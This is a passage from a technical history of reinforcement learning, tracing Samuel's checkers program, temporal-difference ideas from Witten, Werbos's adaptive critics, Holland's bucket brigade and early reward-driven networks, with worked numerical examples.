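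Samuel reported that the weights oscillated, and compared this to the instability that long feedback delays cause in electrical circuits. He fixed the problem by scoring the current position again after changing the weights, and saving that new score for the next comparison. In the example, Alpha would save −24, and the false error would disappear.

He also set a minimum for delta, normally the average of the current weights, and had the program ignore any delta smaller in magnitude. In the example the minimum would be 9 before the update, so a delta of −30 counts. The program gave large deltas extra influence by doubling the change in each correlation if the number of pieces had changed, and quadrupling it if delta was so large that a win or loss was almost certain.

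After a first series of games in which the learning was erratic, Samuel made several further changes, including one to deal with bad play by the opponent. A blunder raises Alpha's next backed-up score, so delta is positive even if the earlier score was right, and the program wrongly credits the terms that happened to be positive. Samuel therefore changed the program so that when delta was positive, it adjusted only the terms whose contributions were opposite in sign to the score.

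Samuel also changed how the program handled deltas below the minimum. It had ignored them, so it gave credit to the positions just before a spectacular move and none to the quieter ones that had made the move possible. This is the temporal credit-assignment problem. The revised program kept the old saved score until delta reached the minimum, however many moves that took, and then corrected the terms of that older position. The saved score stayed up to date because the weights did not change until the correction.

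This could give credit to a position too early in the game. To reduce that risk, Samuel replaced the direct score of the saved position with the score from a very short search, which ended after the first non-capturing move. This made the saved scores more accurate and let him lower the minimum a little.

He also slowed the replacement of terms from one every eight moves to one every 32, because new terms had been reaching the top on too little evidence. Beta now adopted Alpha's formula only after Alpha had won a majority of games, instead of after a single win that might have been luck.

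### Comparison with a gradient step

A present-day programmer would probably use delta more directly. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) uses the name "TD-Root" for Samuel's idea of moving a position's score towards the search value of the next position. For a weighted sum, the gradient step to reduce this difference is the Widrow–Hoff rule with delta in place of the operator's error. That rule appeared a year after Samuel's paper. The step treats the later score as a constant, so the earlier score moves towards the later one and not the reverse. With a step size of 0.01, the weight for mobility in the example changes by 0.01 × (−30) × 2 = −0.6, to 15.4, and the weight for centre control changes by 0.01 × (−30) × (−4) = +1.2, to 3.2. The earlier position now scores 18 instead of 24.

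Both methods change the balance between the two terms in the same direction. But the gradient step uses the size of delta and of each feature, whereas Samuel's rule uses mainly their signs. A delta of −10 would have changed the weights in his program exactly as −30 did. His weights also moved in jumps, because a small change in C could double a weight, halve it, or leave it unchanged. Since each weight depended on the largest C, a change in the leading term could shift all the other weights.

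The two rules also behave differently when the formula is already good. If the remaining errors are unrelated to the features, gradient steps cancel out on average and leave the weights roughly unchanged. In Samuel's procedure, the correlations would all drift towards zero, but their ratios, by then largely due to chance, would still set the weights, so the program could move away from a good set. The minimum for delta gave some protection because it stopped the updates once the errors were small.

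The problem of the opponent's blunders comes from the choice of target, so a gradient step would not have solved it. Veness and colleagues note that a target taken after a real move and reply is accurate only if both players are already strong. They instead compare a position's direct score with the result of a search from that same position, so the opponent's actual reply does not affect the comparison.

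### Samuel's contrast with neural nets

Samuel began the paper by distinguishing two approaches to machine learning. In what he called the "Neural-Net Approach", a researcher starts with a randomly connected network of switches and trains it by reward and punishment. In the other, which Samuel used, the researcher builds the equivalent of a highly organized network that can learn only certain specific things.

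He expected the first approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but not soon, because the networks people could build or simulate were much smaller than those of animals. The second approach required a new program for each application, but it was much more efficient and could be carried out on the computers of the time. In a footnote, Samuel mentioned that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had compared a digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm. Samuel wrote that extending the comparison to the random networks of the 1950s, including Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, "would be unfair to the worm", because its nervous system is quite highly organized.

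Samuel's checkers program and a single Adaline both computed a weighted sum with adjustable weights. They differed mainly in their inputs. Adaline's inputs were the switches of a grid, while each of Samuel's terms was a piece of code he had written to measure something about a checkers position. The checkers program had no hidden units that could form new features, so it could change its features only by exchanging one of his terms for another. Samuel acknowledged that a program should ideally generate its own terms, but wrote that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do it.

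## What Samuel's experiments showed and where the learning failed

For the rote-learning tests, the program kept one formula with four terms. It played a long series of games against itself and people, including several checker masters, and also followed published games. By 1959 it had about 53,000 positions on tape. It played a very good opening and recognized most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and "definitely not" an expert.

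Middle-game positions rarely come up again, and Samuel estimated that the program would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game noticeably better. Storing them at 3.8 words each would take about four million words, but he thought the IBM 704 could work effectively with about one million.

### Two series of games between Alpha and Beta

Samuel first tested learning by generalization in 28 games between Alpha, which adjusted its formula during play, and Beta, which did not. Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights.

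| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading term | Terms involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | 10 |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | 5 |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | 3 |

Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. The leading term changed less often as the series went on, but at least 20 different terms led at some point. Two of them lost the lead and later regained it with the opposite sign, so features that had raised a position's score now lowered it.

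Alpha's results against Beta are a poor measure of its strength, because Beta received Alpha's formula after every game Alpha won. In the first seven games, the program's play was "extremely poor". By the last seven, it was approaching what Samuel called better-than-average play, yet Alpha won only two of them.

Samuel then made the changes described in the previous section, including the rule that Beta received Alpha's formula only after Alpha won a majority of games. In the first 28 games of the new series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6.

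Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable. Beta adopted Alpha's formula less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the copying for some games. Alpha therefore spent more time playing against an outdated version of itself, which would have raised its score even if it had learned no better. Alpha also started the second series with terms chosen from the results of the first, but not with their weights.

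The weights are better evidence that the changes worked. About 13 games into the new series, the program detected that many terms had started with the wrong sign, and after 31 or 32 games the weights were fairly steady. Samuel thought this stability might have slowed learning at the start. He also cautioned that he had run too few games to prove that the procedure was stable or would find the best weights.

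Unlike the rote learner, the generalizing program soon played a good middle game and usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead. But its openings were poor, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that rote learning helps most when results are long delayed or a special technique is needed, and that generalization helps most when positions vary greatly and consequences come soon. In an ending with three kings, the piece count can stay the same for many moves, so delta has little change to measure.

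Samuel suggested combining the two methods. Every change in the formula would make the stored scores out of date, so one of his proposals was to let the formula settle before the program began storing positions.

### No link to the result of the game

Delta compares two scores from the same formula. If that formula gives every position the same score, delta is always zero, so the learning rule would never move Alpha away from that formula. In the footnote mentioned earlier, Samuel called this a "logical fallacy" in his argument and relied on the fixed piece-advantage term to prevent it.

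Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, answered that the fixed term makes a useless formula less likely but still possible, because the adjustable terms can cancel it. Suppose the fixed term gives 10 points for each extra piece, and two adjustable terms count the extra pieces on the left and right halves of the board. If both have a weight of −10, every position scores zero. Samuel's list had no such pair of terms, so an exact cancellation was unlikely. But the rule favored formulas whose scores agreed, and a formula's scores could agree more closely without predicting the winner any better.

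The methods that Sutton studied end each sequence of predictions with the actual outcome, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and correct the last prediction towards it. A constant score of 0.5 would therefore be wrong at the end of every game that somebody won. Samuel's procedure never explicitly corrected the score of the last position. Neither of his 1959 methods recorded whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss, although IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* describes the program as doing so.

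Wins and losses did affect Alpha in another way. If Alpha's formula scored all positions alike, Alpha would play badly and lose to Beta. After three losses, the program would set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel and Sutton both thought this drastic step helped, but gave different explanations.

Samuel believed that Alpha had reached a lesser peak, where its formula was fairly good and any small change made it worse. Sutton suggested that Alpha might instead have reached a formula whose scores changed little during a game and had little to do with winning. If Sutton was right, the deltas just before a reset should have been unusually small. Samuel's paper does not give their sizes, and it does not compare learning with and without resets, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

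There is some reason to prefer Sutton's explanation, because Samuel's picture of a climb towards a peak assumes that the adjustments improve Alpha's play. They only make its scores more consistent, which could also make its play worse. But some resets may have been due to chance alone, since Beta often had a recent copy of Alpha's formula and Alpha could easily lose three games to it by bad luck.

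Jens Christensen and Richard Korf tried a simplified version of Samuel's procedure, also without fixed values for final positions, and their early results were promising. Sutton inferred that linking position values to game outcomes may be critical for a good theory but is apparently not strictly necessary for good performance.

### Deeper search and learning from experts

In his 1967 paper, Samuel listed the main defects of the earlier program. It could not invent new terms, its formula wrongly assumed that the terms contributed independently, it learned slowly, its search was inefficient, and it had no strategy. He reported some progress on all of these except the first.

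The search now used *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. The name is unrelated to the players Alpha and Beta. In the minimax example given earlier, move A guarantees White a score of +1. Black's second reply to move B leads to −7, so B is worse than A and the program can skip the third reply. Black's first reply to move C leads to 0, which is also worse than +1, so the program can skip the other two. The program examines six positions instead of nine and still chooses A.

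Pruning saves the most work when the program looks at the best moves first. Samuel calculated that with eight moves in every position and a perfect order, a ten-ply search would examine about 66,000 positions and take five minutes. Without pruning, it would examine about a billion positions and take more than 1,000 hours. To get closer to the ideal order, the program ran a short preliminary search and sorted the moves by its results. Pruning alone reduced the effective number of moves per position from about 6 to about 4, and the best ordering reduced it to 2.6.

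Samuel also replaced the weighted sum with *signature tables*, based on a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. A signature table has a separate entry for every combination of values of a few features. One feature is +1 if only the program's side fully controls its back row, −1 if only the opponent does, and 0 otherwise. A table can make back-row control valuable in one combination and nearly worthless in another, whereas a weighted sum always gives it the same importance.

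A single table for all 27 features would have needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Samuel divided the features into nine groups of three and gave each group a table with 105 entries. The program rounded the output of each table to one of five levels. Three further tables each combined three of these outputs, and a last table combined their results. This arrangement needed only 1,663 entries for each of six phases of the game, but it could represent interactions between features in different groups only through the rounded outputs.

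To fill the tables, Samuel used about 250,000 positions from published games between masters. Most of the games were draws, and from the others he used only the winner's moves. Suppose a position has eight legal moves. The program finds the table entries that correspond to each move. It adds 7 to a total A for the entries of the master's move, and 1 to a total D for the entries of each of the other seven. The value of an entry is

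(A − D) / (A + D)

so an entry with A = 7 and D = 3 is worth 0.4. Many entries stayed empty even after 100,000 positions, and the program had to estimate them from related ones.

For comparison with the signature tables, Samuel trained a weighted sum on the same games. He again used the measure (L − H)/(L + H), but H now also included moves that scored the same as the master's. The weighted sum stopped improving at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, while the signature tables reached 0.48 after about 173,000. This means the weighted sum rated 63 per cent of the alternatives below the master's move, and the tables rated 74 per cent below it. In 64 per cent of 895 test positions, the tables rated at most one other move as highly as the master's. The program searched only one ply for these comparisons, except when captures were pending, so the results mainly reflect the quality of the scores.

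These results show how well each method imitated masters, not how well it would play. Samuel recognized that the published move might not be the only good one and was occasionally a mistake. Still, the masters' moves gave the program a standard that did not depend on its own formula. A formula that scored every move alike would get −1 on Samuel's measure, the worst possible result, whereas the 1959 rule would not have corrected it.

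Book learning was also much faster, at 300 to 600 moves a minute compared with about one a minute in real games. Samuel wrote that the program no longer had to depend on the earlier "unreliable techniques" for assigning credit. But this was supervised learning, in which a person supplies the right answer for each example. The program no longer learned from the difference between its own successive scores, and it needed a library of expert games.

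### How well the program played

The program's most famous game was its 1962 win against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. Samuel arranged the match because the editors of a book on artificial intelligence wanted to print the program's best game. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* calls Nealey the state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the country, and credits the program with "championship level checkers".

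Jonathan Schaeffer disputed this in a book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, no recognized master had ever won it, and he did not play in the leading national events. Schaeffer also checked the game with Chinook, a much stronger checkers program from the 1990s. The position was a draw until move 16, when Nealey moved the last man guarding his back row and let the program get a king. At move 25 the program weakened its own back row and gave Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it. Nealey still wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep".

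The program's later results were much worse:

| Date | Opponent | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Robert Nealey | 1 win |
| 1963 rematch | Nealey, by mail | 5 draws, 1 loss |
| 1965 | Walter Hellman, world champion, by mail | 4 losses |
| 1965 | Hellman, in one hurried game in person | 1 draw |
| 1966 | Hellman and the challenger Derek Oldbury | 8 losses |
| By 1967 | K. D. Hanson, Pacific Coast champion | Lost on two occasions |

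Several masters told Samuel that the program's main weakness was its failure to follow a consistent plan. He tried to correct this by giving extra weight to the groups of features in which each side was strongest, but the results were disappointing and he dropped the idea.

In May 1977 the program played two games against a new program from Duke University. Samuel (1977) reported in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* that the Duke program seemed to have a possible win in both when time ran out. Neither program was close to the best human players. Truscott, who wrote the Duke program with Eric Jensen, later quoted an estimate from an August 1977 checkers bulletin that several thousand "average Class B players" could easily beat either one.

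In 1988 Sutton wrote that Samuel's learning procedure had played an important part in improving the program "until it rivaled human checker masters". Samuel himself wrote in 1967 that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". The program's results fit Samuel's assessment better. Both statements could be true if it had regularly drawn with masters, but most of its draws were against Nealey, and its only recorded success against Hellman, Oldbury and Hanson was the hurried draw of 1965.

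In that sentence, Sutton also gives the 1959 procedure credit that belongs partly to later work. The weights the program used against Hellman came from about 150,000 moves in published games, and alpha-beta pruning let it search much further ahead. Its games against masters are therefore weak evidence about learning from successive scores. The first series of 1959 is better evidence for that method. The program started with equal weights and played very poorly, but by games 15 to 21 some fairly good amateur opponents found it "tricky but beatable".

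## Fitting Bellman's equation from data: Witten, Werbos and Holland

Samuel's program had the rules of checkers, so it could check its scores by searching ahead. A factory controller or a robot often has no such rules. It can record only the state it was in, the reward it received and the state that came next. Ian Witten, Paul Werbos and John Holland each proposed a way to correct an earlier estimate using a later one. Witten and Werbos worked on optimal control, Holland on systems of competing rules.

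### Witten's adaptive controller

Witten's 1977 paper, *An Adaptive Optimal Controller for Discrete-Time Markov Environments*, describes a controller that observes a state, receives a reward, chooses an action and repeats this indefinitely. An environment is Markov if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The environment of the firm with the prototype is Markov because each test has a 50% chance of success, however many have failed before.

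Witten built the controller from smaller linked controllers. Each had to learn which of several actions gave the most reward, but he did not specify their internal design. If they compared only immediate rewards, the firm's controller would always sell the prototype, because testing brings in no money that year. The smaller controllers therefore also need a prediction of later rewards.

Sutton credits Witten with the first proposal to correct such a prediction by the discrepancy

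r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received and s′ is the state actually reached. The program adds a fraction α of this discrepancy to V(s). This is the temporal-difference error for discounted rewards.

Suppose the firm's current estimates are 5 for a prototype, 6 for a device under test and 10 for an approved product, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. If the test succeeds, the discrepancy is 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, and the estimate for a device under test rises to 6.3. If the test fails, the discrepancy is 0.9 × 5 − 6 = −1.5, and the estimate falls to 5.85. The chance of success is one half, so the average change is +0.075. The Bellman equation with the same estimates gives 6.75 for a device under test, and a tenth of the way from 6 to 6.75 is also 0.075. So on average the program moves its estimate toward the Bellman value without being given the chance of success.

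Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, explain this as two substitutions in the Bellman equation. The reward received replaces the expected reward, and the estimate for the state reached replaces the average estimate over all possible next states. Dynamic programming needs the transition probabilities to calculate that average, while the learner samples next states from the real system.

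Witten also proposed a theorem about the convergence of his method, but Sutton concluded in 1988 that it appeared to be false. Convergence is hard to prove for such a controller because the correct values depend on its policy, which it changes while it is still estimating those values. Sutton's convergence proof covered only prediction, where the policy is fixed.

### Derivatives through an ordered system

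Werbos wanted a theory of intelligence in the brain. In *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, Werbos (1998) traces his idea to a 1968 paper in which he argued that a machine could learn from reward by approximating dynamic programming. The 1968 paper suggested a learning procedure based on simple linear rules, which neither he nor anyone else pursued. His thesis proposal at Harvard, which he dates to 1971 in one passage and 1972 in another, contained a more developed design, but his committee insisted that he concentrate on one component, an efficient way to calculate derivatives.

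That became the main subject of his 1974 thesis. The method applies to an *ordered system*, in which a program can calculate a series of quantities one at a time, each from the ones before it. Werbos, in *Backpropagation Through Time*, gives a small example:

z₂ = 4z₁

z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂

If z₁ rises by 1, z₃ rises by 3 through the first term of the second equation. z₂ also rises by 4, which adds another 20 to z₃. The ordinary partial derivative of z₃ with respect to z₁ is 3 because it includes only the direct effect, while the *ordered derivative* includes both effects and is 23.

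The program finds ordered derivatives by starting at the final quantity and working backwards. The derivative with respect to z₂ is 5, so the derivative with respect to z₁ is 3 + 4 × 5 = 23. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every earlier quantity, even if there are thousands. An alternative is to change each input slightly and recalculate the result, but this takes a separate run for each input.

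When Werbos presented the idea in 1972, the Harvard faculty doubted that such complicated calculations were valid, so he proved a chain rule for ordered derivatives. In 1974 he used the method to estimate a model from real data that predicted nationalism and social communications. The method is now called backpropagation when applied to neural networks, but it works for any ordered system of known, differentiable functions. In *Neurocontrol and Fuzzy Logic*, Werbos recalled that this general version had attracted little attention, partly because the mathematics was unfamiliar and difficult.

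Ordered derivatives are useful for control because an action usually affects later rewards indirectly, by changing the next state. If a program has a differentiable model of how the action changes the state and a differentiable value function to estimate the rewards that follow, it can use a backward pass through both to find how to improve the action.

### Heuristic dynamic programming

Werbos published this method in 1977 as *heuristic dynamic programming* (HDP), in *Advanced Forecasting Methods for Global Crisis Warning and Models of Intelligence*. Barto and colleagues, who had developed similar methods separately, wrote that Werbos was the first person they knew of to suggest such algorithms in the context of dynamic programming.

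In the form that Werbos later set out, HDP has three adjustable parts. The *critic* estimates J(x), the value of being in state x. The *model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. The *action network* chooses the action u. Each part can be a neural network or any other differentiable formula with adjustable weights. Werbos uses U for the immediate reward, or *utility*, and an interest rate r for discounting, so 1/(1 + r) has the role of γ. One round of learning goes as follows:

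1. The program observes state x, chooses action u and records the utility U.
2. It gets a next state x′, either by waiting to see what happens or by simulating the step with the model.
3. It calculates the target U + J(x′)/(1 + r).
4. It changes the critic's weights to move J(x) towards this target. It treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on the same weights.
5. It calculates how a small change in u would affect U + J(x′)/(1 + r), by working backwards through the critic and the model. It then changes the action network's weights to increase this sum, or to reduce it if U is a cost.

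The Bellman equation uses the expected J of the next state, but step 2 gives only one possible next state. The differences average out over many small changes, as they did for the firm's tests. If the program waits for the real next state, steps 1 to 4 amount to Witten's update with adjustable weights instead of a separate number for each state.

Werbos compared HDP with a standard kind of adaptive control. Their layouts are almost the same, but the standard controller is designed to minimize the error at the next step, while HDP uses the critic's J. He illustrated the difference with a fisherman who controls a lake and has to meet a quota. One month the fish population dips and the catch falls slightly short. The fisherman fishes harder the next month and meets the quota, but this leaves fewer young fish to grow. He has to fish harder still every month after that, until the fish die out.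 With an accurate critic, J would have included a penalty for the lost young fish in the first month.

### Learning the slope of J

Werbos worried that HDP would learn slowly on large problems. Between 1977 and 1981 he also published *dual heuristic programming*, or DHP, in which the critic learns the derivatives of J instead of J itself. For each state variable, it estimates how much J would change if that variable rose slightly. Economists call these derivatives shadow prices. In a factory, HDP's critic would estimate the value of the whole stockroom, while DHP's would estimate the value of one more unit of each item.

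An example with a single state variable shows how the two targets are related. Suppose a room is x degrees too warm, and every hour a controller changes the temperature by u degrees, so the next hour's excess is x′ = x + u. The hourly cost is x² for discomfort plus u² for energy, with no discounting. The controller's current policy removes half the excess each hour, so u = −0.5x.

Let the HDP critic have the form J(x) = cx², with one adjustable weight c that starts at 1. Werbos used quadratic critics for linear systems with quadratic costs, because the true J is then also quadratic. The matching DHP critic estimates the slope of J, λ(x) = 2cx.

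At x = 4 the controller sets u = −2, and the next state is x′ = 2. The cost for this hour is 16 + 4 = 20 and the critic's estimate is J(2) = 4, so the HDP target is 20 + 4 = 24.

For DHP, the program computes how much one more degree would add to the discomfort and energy terms, now and later, at the current rate of change. The discomfort term contributes 2 × 4 = 8. The controller would also cool by an extra half degree, which contributes 2 through the energy term. Half of the extra degree would remain an hour later, when the critic estimates the slope as λ(2) = 4, so the next state contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. The target is the sum, 8 + 2 + 2 = 12.

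| At x = 4, with c = 1 | HDP | DHP |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate | 16 | 8 |
| From the current hour | 20 | 10 |
| From the next state | 4 | 2 |
| Target | 24 | 12 |
| Error | 8 | 4 |
| Correct value for this policy | 26.67 | 13.33 |

The gradient step for HDP multiplies the error by x² = 16. With a step size of 0.001, c rises by 0.128, to 1.128. The target is still too low because it includes the critic's estimate for x = 2, but it rises as c rises. Repeated steps bring c to 5/3 in both methods, where the target equals the estimate.

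The controller can now improve its action. At x = 4 and u = −2, the energy term has a slope of 2u = −4 with respect to u. The cost-to-go of the next state has a slope of 2 × (5/3) × 2 = 6.67, and a change in u changes x′ by the same amount. The total slope is +2.67, so the controller should lower u and cool the room more. The sum of the energy cost and J(x′) is lowest at u = −2.5, which removes 62.5 per cent of the excess. If the critic learns the values for this new policy and the controller improves its action again, the fraction approaches the best one, about 61.8 per cent. This is Bellman's second method of successive approximation, which starts with a guess at the policy.

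HDP has to differentiate its critic to get the figure of 6.67, whereas DHP's critic outputs it directly. In a building with 100 rooms, HDP would get one error for the whole building at each step and would have to determine which temperatures were responsible, while DHP would get 100 errors, one for each room. But DHP needs a model to train its critic as well as its controller, because the critic's training target depends on how a change in the current state would affect the next one.

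DHP also avoids a difficulty with problems that never end. Suppose random draughts change the room's temperature every hour by an amount with mean zero and variance 0.3. Under the original policy, the cost then averages 0.5 an hour forever, so the undiscounted total is infinite. HDP can subtract this average, which Werbos writes as U₀, from every target, but only if it is known or estimated. DHP can ignore it because the slope of a constant is zero.

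Another method, *globalized dual heuristic programming* (GDHP), trains a critic to estimate J using errors in both J and its slopes. This requires second derivatives, and as of 1998 Werbos knew of only one pair of researchers who claimed to have made GDHP work.

### From published design to working program

In 1987 Werbos published a fuller account of approximate dynamic programming, including GDHP and possible uses in factories and brain research. He also suggested that a system could improve by learning from simulated experience, which he compared to dreaming. Sutton noticed the paper, and the contacts that followed helped bring about a 1988 workshop in New Hampshire on neural networks for control.

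The book from that workshop appeared in 1990 and included a chapter by Werbos, "A Menu of Designs for Reinforcement Learning Over Time". Adaptive critics were one of five general designs he identified in the field. Werbos later warned that the book's pseudocode contained typographical errors "so severe that it is almost useless".

Werbos had tested the derivative method on data in 1974, but HDP, DHP and GDHP were not implemented until much later. By his own account, critics were first combined with a model and an action network in 1993, sixteen years after the paper that introduced HDP. A related critic, which takes the action as an input and does not need a model, had been used to manufacture composite parts by 1992. The early publications therefore show when he proposed the methods but give no evidence of how well they worked.

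In 1998 he concluded that none of the three methods had the unconditional stability he was looking for, even with a linear system and no noise. Each method has a variant that also accounts for the effect of the weights on the target. These variants were stable under those conditions, but with noise they almost always converged to the wrong weights.

### Holland's bucket brigade

Holland's method assigned values to rules instead of states. His *classifier systems* contain many rules of the form "if this message is present, post that message". Messages go on a shared list, where they can trigger other rules, and some cause actions in the outside world. Several rules may match the list at once, so the system holds an auction. Each matching rule bids an amount that depends on its *strength*, an adjustable number, and on how specific its condition is. The rules with the highest bids post their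 messages.

The *bucket brigade*, which Sutton cites from a 1986 publication by Holland, adjusts the rules' strengths. A rule that wins the auction loses strength equal to its bid. If its message then triggers other rules, it gains strength equal to their bids. If several rules posted the same message, they split this gain equally. A rule that achieves a goal receives a payoff from the environment. The algorithm is named after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire, because strength passes back from rule to rule much as the buckets pass from person to person.

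Suppose rule A triggers rule B, B triggers rule C, and C earns a payoff of 10. All three conditions are equally specific, every rule bids a tenth of its strength, and all the strengths start at 50:

| After run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 50 | 50.5 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 50.05 | 51.4 | 63.55 |
| Many | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first run, C pays 5 and receives 10, while A and B each pay 5 and get 5 back. In the third run, B pays 5.05 and receives C's bid of 5.95, so it gains 0.9. That is a tenth of the difference between the two strengths, 59.5 − 50.5. In general, a rule in the middle of this chain changes by

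0.1 × (strength of the next rule − its own strength)

Sutton pointed out that TD(0), the simplest method in his 1988 paper, changes predictions in this way, moving each one a fraction of the way towards the one that immediately follows it. The strengths in the example end at ten times the payoff, so every rule's bid ends up equal to the payoff of 10 and serves as a prediction of it. The example also shows a drawback of learning only from the next step. The effect of the higher payoff moves back by one rule per run, so A's strength does not change until the third run, and then by only 0.05.

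The two methods differ most in how they assign credit. TD methods assign it by order in time, while the bucket brigade assigns it by which rule activated another. Suppose a robot has two active rules, one posting "door ahead" and the other "battery low". The first message triggers a rule that opens the door. In the bucket brigade, the door-opening rule passes credit only to the rule that posted "door ahead". A linear TD(0) predictor with one feature for each message would adjust the weights of both features, because both messages were present just before the door opened.

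The bucket brigade handles temporal and structural credit assignment with a single mechanism, whereas TD learning in a multilayer network relies on backpropagation for the structural part. In 1988 Sutton regarded the relative advantages of the two approaches as an open question. He also noted that the bucket brigade lacked Samuel's safeguard of rescoring the current position after each weight change.

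### Models, approximation and evidence

Witten's and Holland's methods need no model of the environment. HDP can train its critic without a model but needs one to improve its actions. DHP needs one for both.

| Method | Use of a model | What it adjusts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witten's controller | None | Predictions for individual states | A proposed theorem that appears to be false |
| HDP | To improve actions | Weights of a network or formula for J | Model-based implementations from 1993 |
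| DHP | To train the critic and improve actions | Weights of a network or formula for the slopes of J | Model-based implementations from 1993 |
| Bucket brigade | None | One strength per rule | Used in classifier systems, but without a convergence theory in 1988 |

A model can be useful without being very accurate. In *Partial, Noisy and Qualitative Models for Adaptive Critic Based Neurocontrol*, Thaddeus Shannon later trained DHP controllers in simulation to make a nonlinear process with two controls follow a moving target. The average error was 0.30 with an exact model and 0.40 with one that gave only the signs of the derivatives. But when the task was balancing a pole on a cart, adding relatively small amounts of random noise to the model could make training fail.

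Of the three researchers, only Werbos directly addressed the problem that had stopped Bellman and Dreyfus, the size of the table. If every state has its own prediction, experience in one state doesn't improve the prediction for a similar state that the controller has never visited. A rule in a classifier system can apply to many situations, so Holland's method generalizes, but only as far as its rules' conditions allow. Werbos's critic could estimate values for new states from a limited number of weights, as Bellman and Dreyfus's polynomials did, and it could learn those weights from observed transitions.

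## Learning from reward in neuron-like units

Werbos's HDP needs a model of the environment to improve its actions. A program without a model can instead try different actions and repeat the ones that bring reward. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson combined this trial-and-error learning with a critic in a system that balanced a pole on a cart. Psychologists had long studied trial-and-error learning in animals. Edward Thorndike's 1911 *law of effect* holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation if satisfaction followed it there, and less likely if discomfort did.

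### Errors and evaluations

The Widrow–Hoff rule also learns from mistakes, but it needs more information. In the earlier example the prediction was 2 and the desired output was 5, so the error of +3 gave the direction and size of the correction. Someone who only evaluated the output might give it a score of −3. The learner cannot tell from that score whether 5 or −1 would have been better, so it has to try another output and compare the scores. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) points out that an evaluation may equal the size of an error but does not include its direction.

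An evaluation can also come from someone who doesn't know the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, Barto (2019) compares such an evaluator to a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing how to improve it. Similarly, a person can judge an arm movement without knowing which nerve cells produced it.

When Barto and Sutton reviewed early machine learning research in the late 1970s, they found surprisingly little work on learning from evaluations. Barto thinks this is because many researchers believed they were studying trial and error when they were correcting errors. In 1960, for example, Widrow and Hoff compared their procedure to a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation", although their rule requires the right answer for every example. Barto's other example is Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who in 1954 simulated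 a network that learned from reward and then turned to pattern recognition, which does not require reward. In Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto suggests "trial-and-evaluation" as a better name than "trial and error".

### Farley and Clark's network

In the network Clark and Farley (1955) describe in *Generalization of Pattern Recognition in a Self-Organizing System*, each unit added up the excitation it received, which faded with time, and fired when the total passed a threshold. It then excited other units through connections with weights from 0 to 15. The network's output was the difference between two groups in the number of units firing.

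Farley and Clark wanted one input pattern to push this output down and another to push it up. At every instant, a part of the program called the modifier checked whether the output had moved in the right direction. If it had, the modifier added 1 to every weight that had just helped fire a unit. If the output had moved the wrong way, the modifier subtracted 1 from those weights.

The modifier ignored what happened inside the network, so it often changed a weight in the wrong direction. But if 55 of every 100 changes to a weight are increases, the weight still ends up 10 steps higher, unless it reaches its limit. Clark and Farley called this effect "statistical cooperation". They also added random noise, which helped when the network got stuck in a short cycle of activity.

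In 1955 Farley and Clark trained three networks of 16 units on the patterns 11110000 and 00001111, fixed the weights, and tested all 256 possible inputs. By majority vote, the networks put about 80 patterns in the same class as 11110000, and only six of those had more ones in the second half than in the first. Barto cites their 1955 paper for the turn to pattern recognition, but its networks still learned by the 1954 rule. The modifier based its reward on a known right direction for each training pattern, so a reader could easily mistake this for error correction.

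### Minsky's machine

Minsky and Dean Edmonds built their reward-driven machine in the summer of 1951, according to *The Scientist*, though it is often dated to 1954, the year of Minsky's doctoral thesis. Minsky also lists a January 1952 report on the hardware in his *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*. The machine had 40 units, and a knob on each one set the probability that it would pass on an incoming signal. If the signal got through, it charged a capacitor, which lost its charge over the next few seconds.

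An experimenter rewarded the machine by pressing a button. A motor then drove a chain that ran past all 40 knobs, and a clutch connected the chain to the knobs of units that had recently fired. In Web of Stories' *Show and tell*, recorded in 2011, Minsky recalled that the size of the adjustment depended on how long ago the unit had fired. If a capacitor lost half its charge every second, a unit that had fired two seconds before the reward might get a quarter of the full adjustment.

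The machine slowly learned to run a simulated maze, but Minsky soon decided that the theory behind it was not good enough. The machine strengthened whatever had happened before a reward and did not predict what would happen next. In *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, he recalled that his thesis was about machines that would look ahead and compare predictions. The thesis also covered secondary reinforcement, in which a signal associated with reward becomes rewarding itself.

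### Learning with a critic

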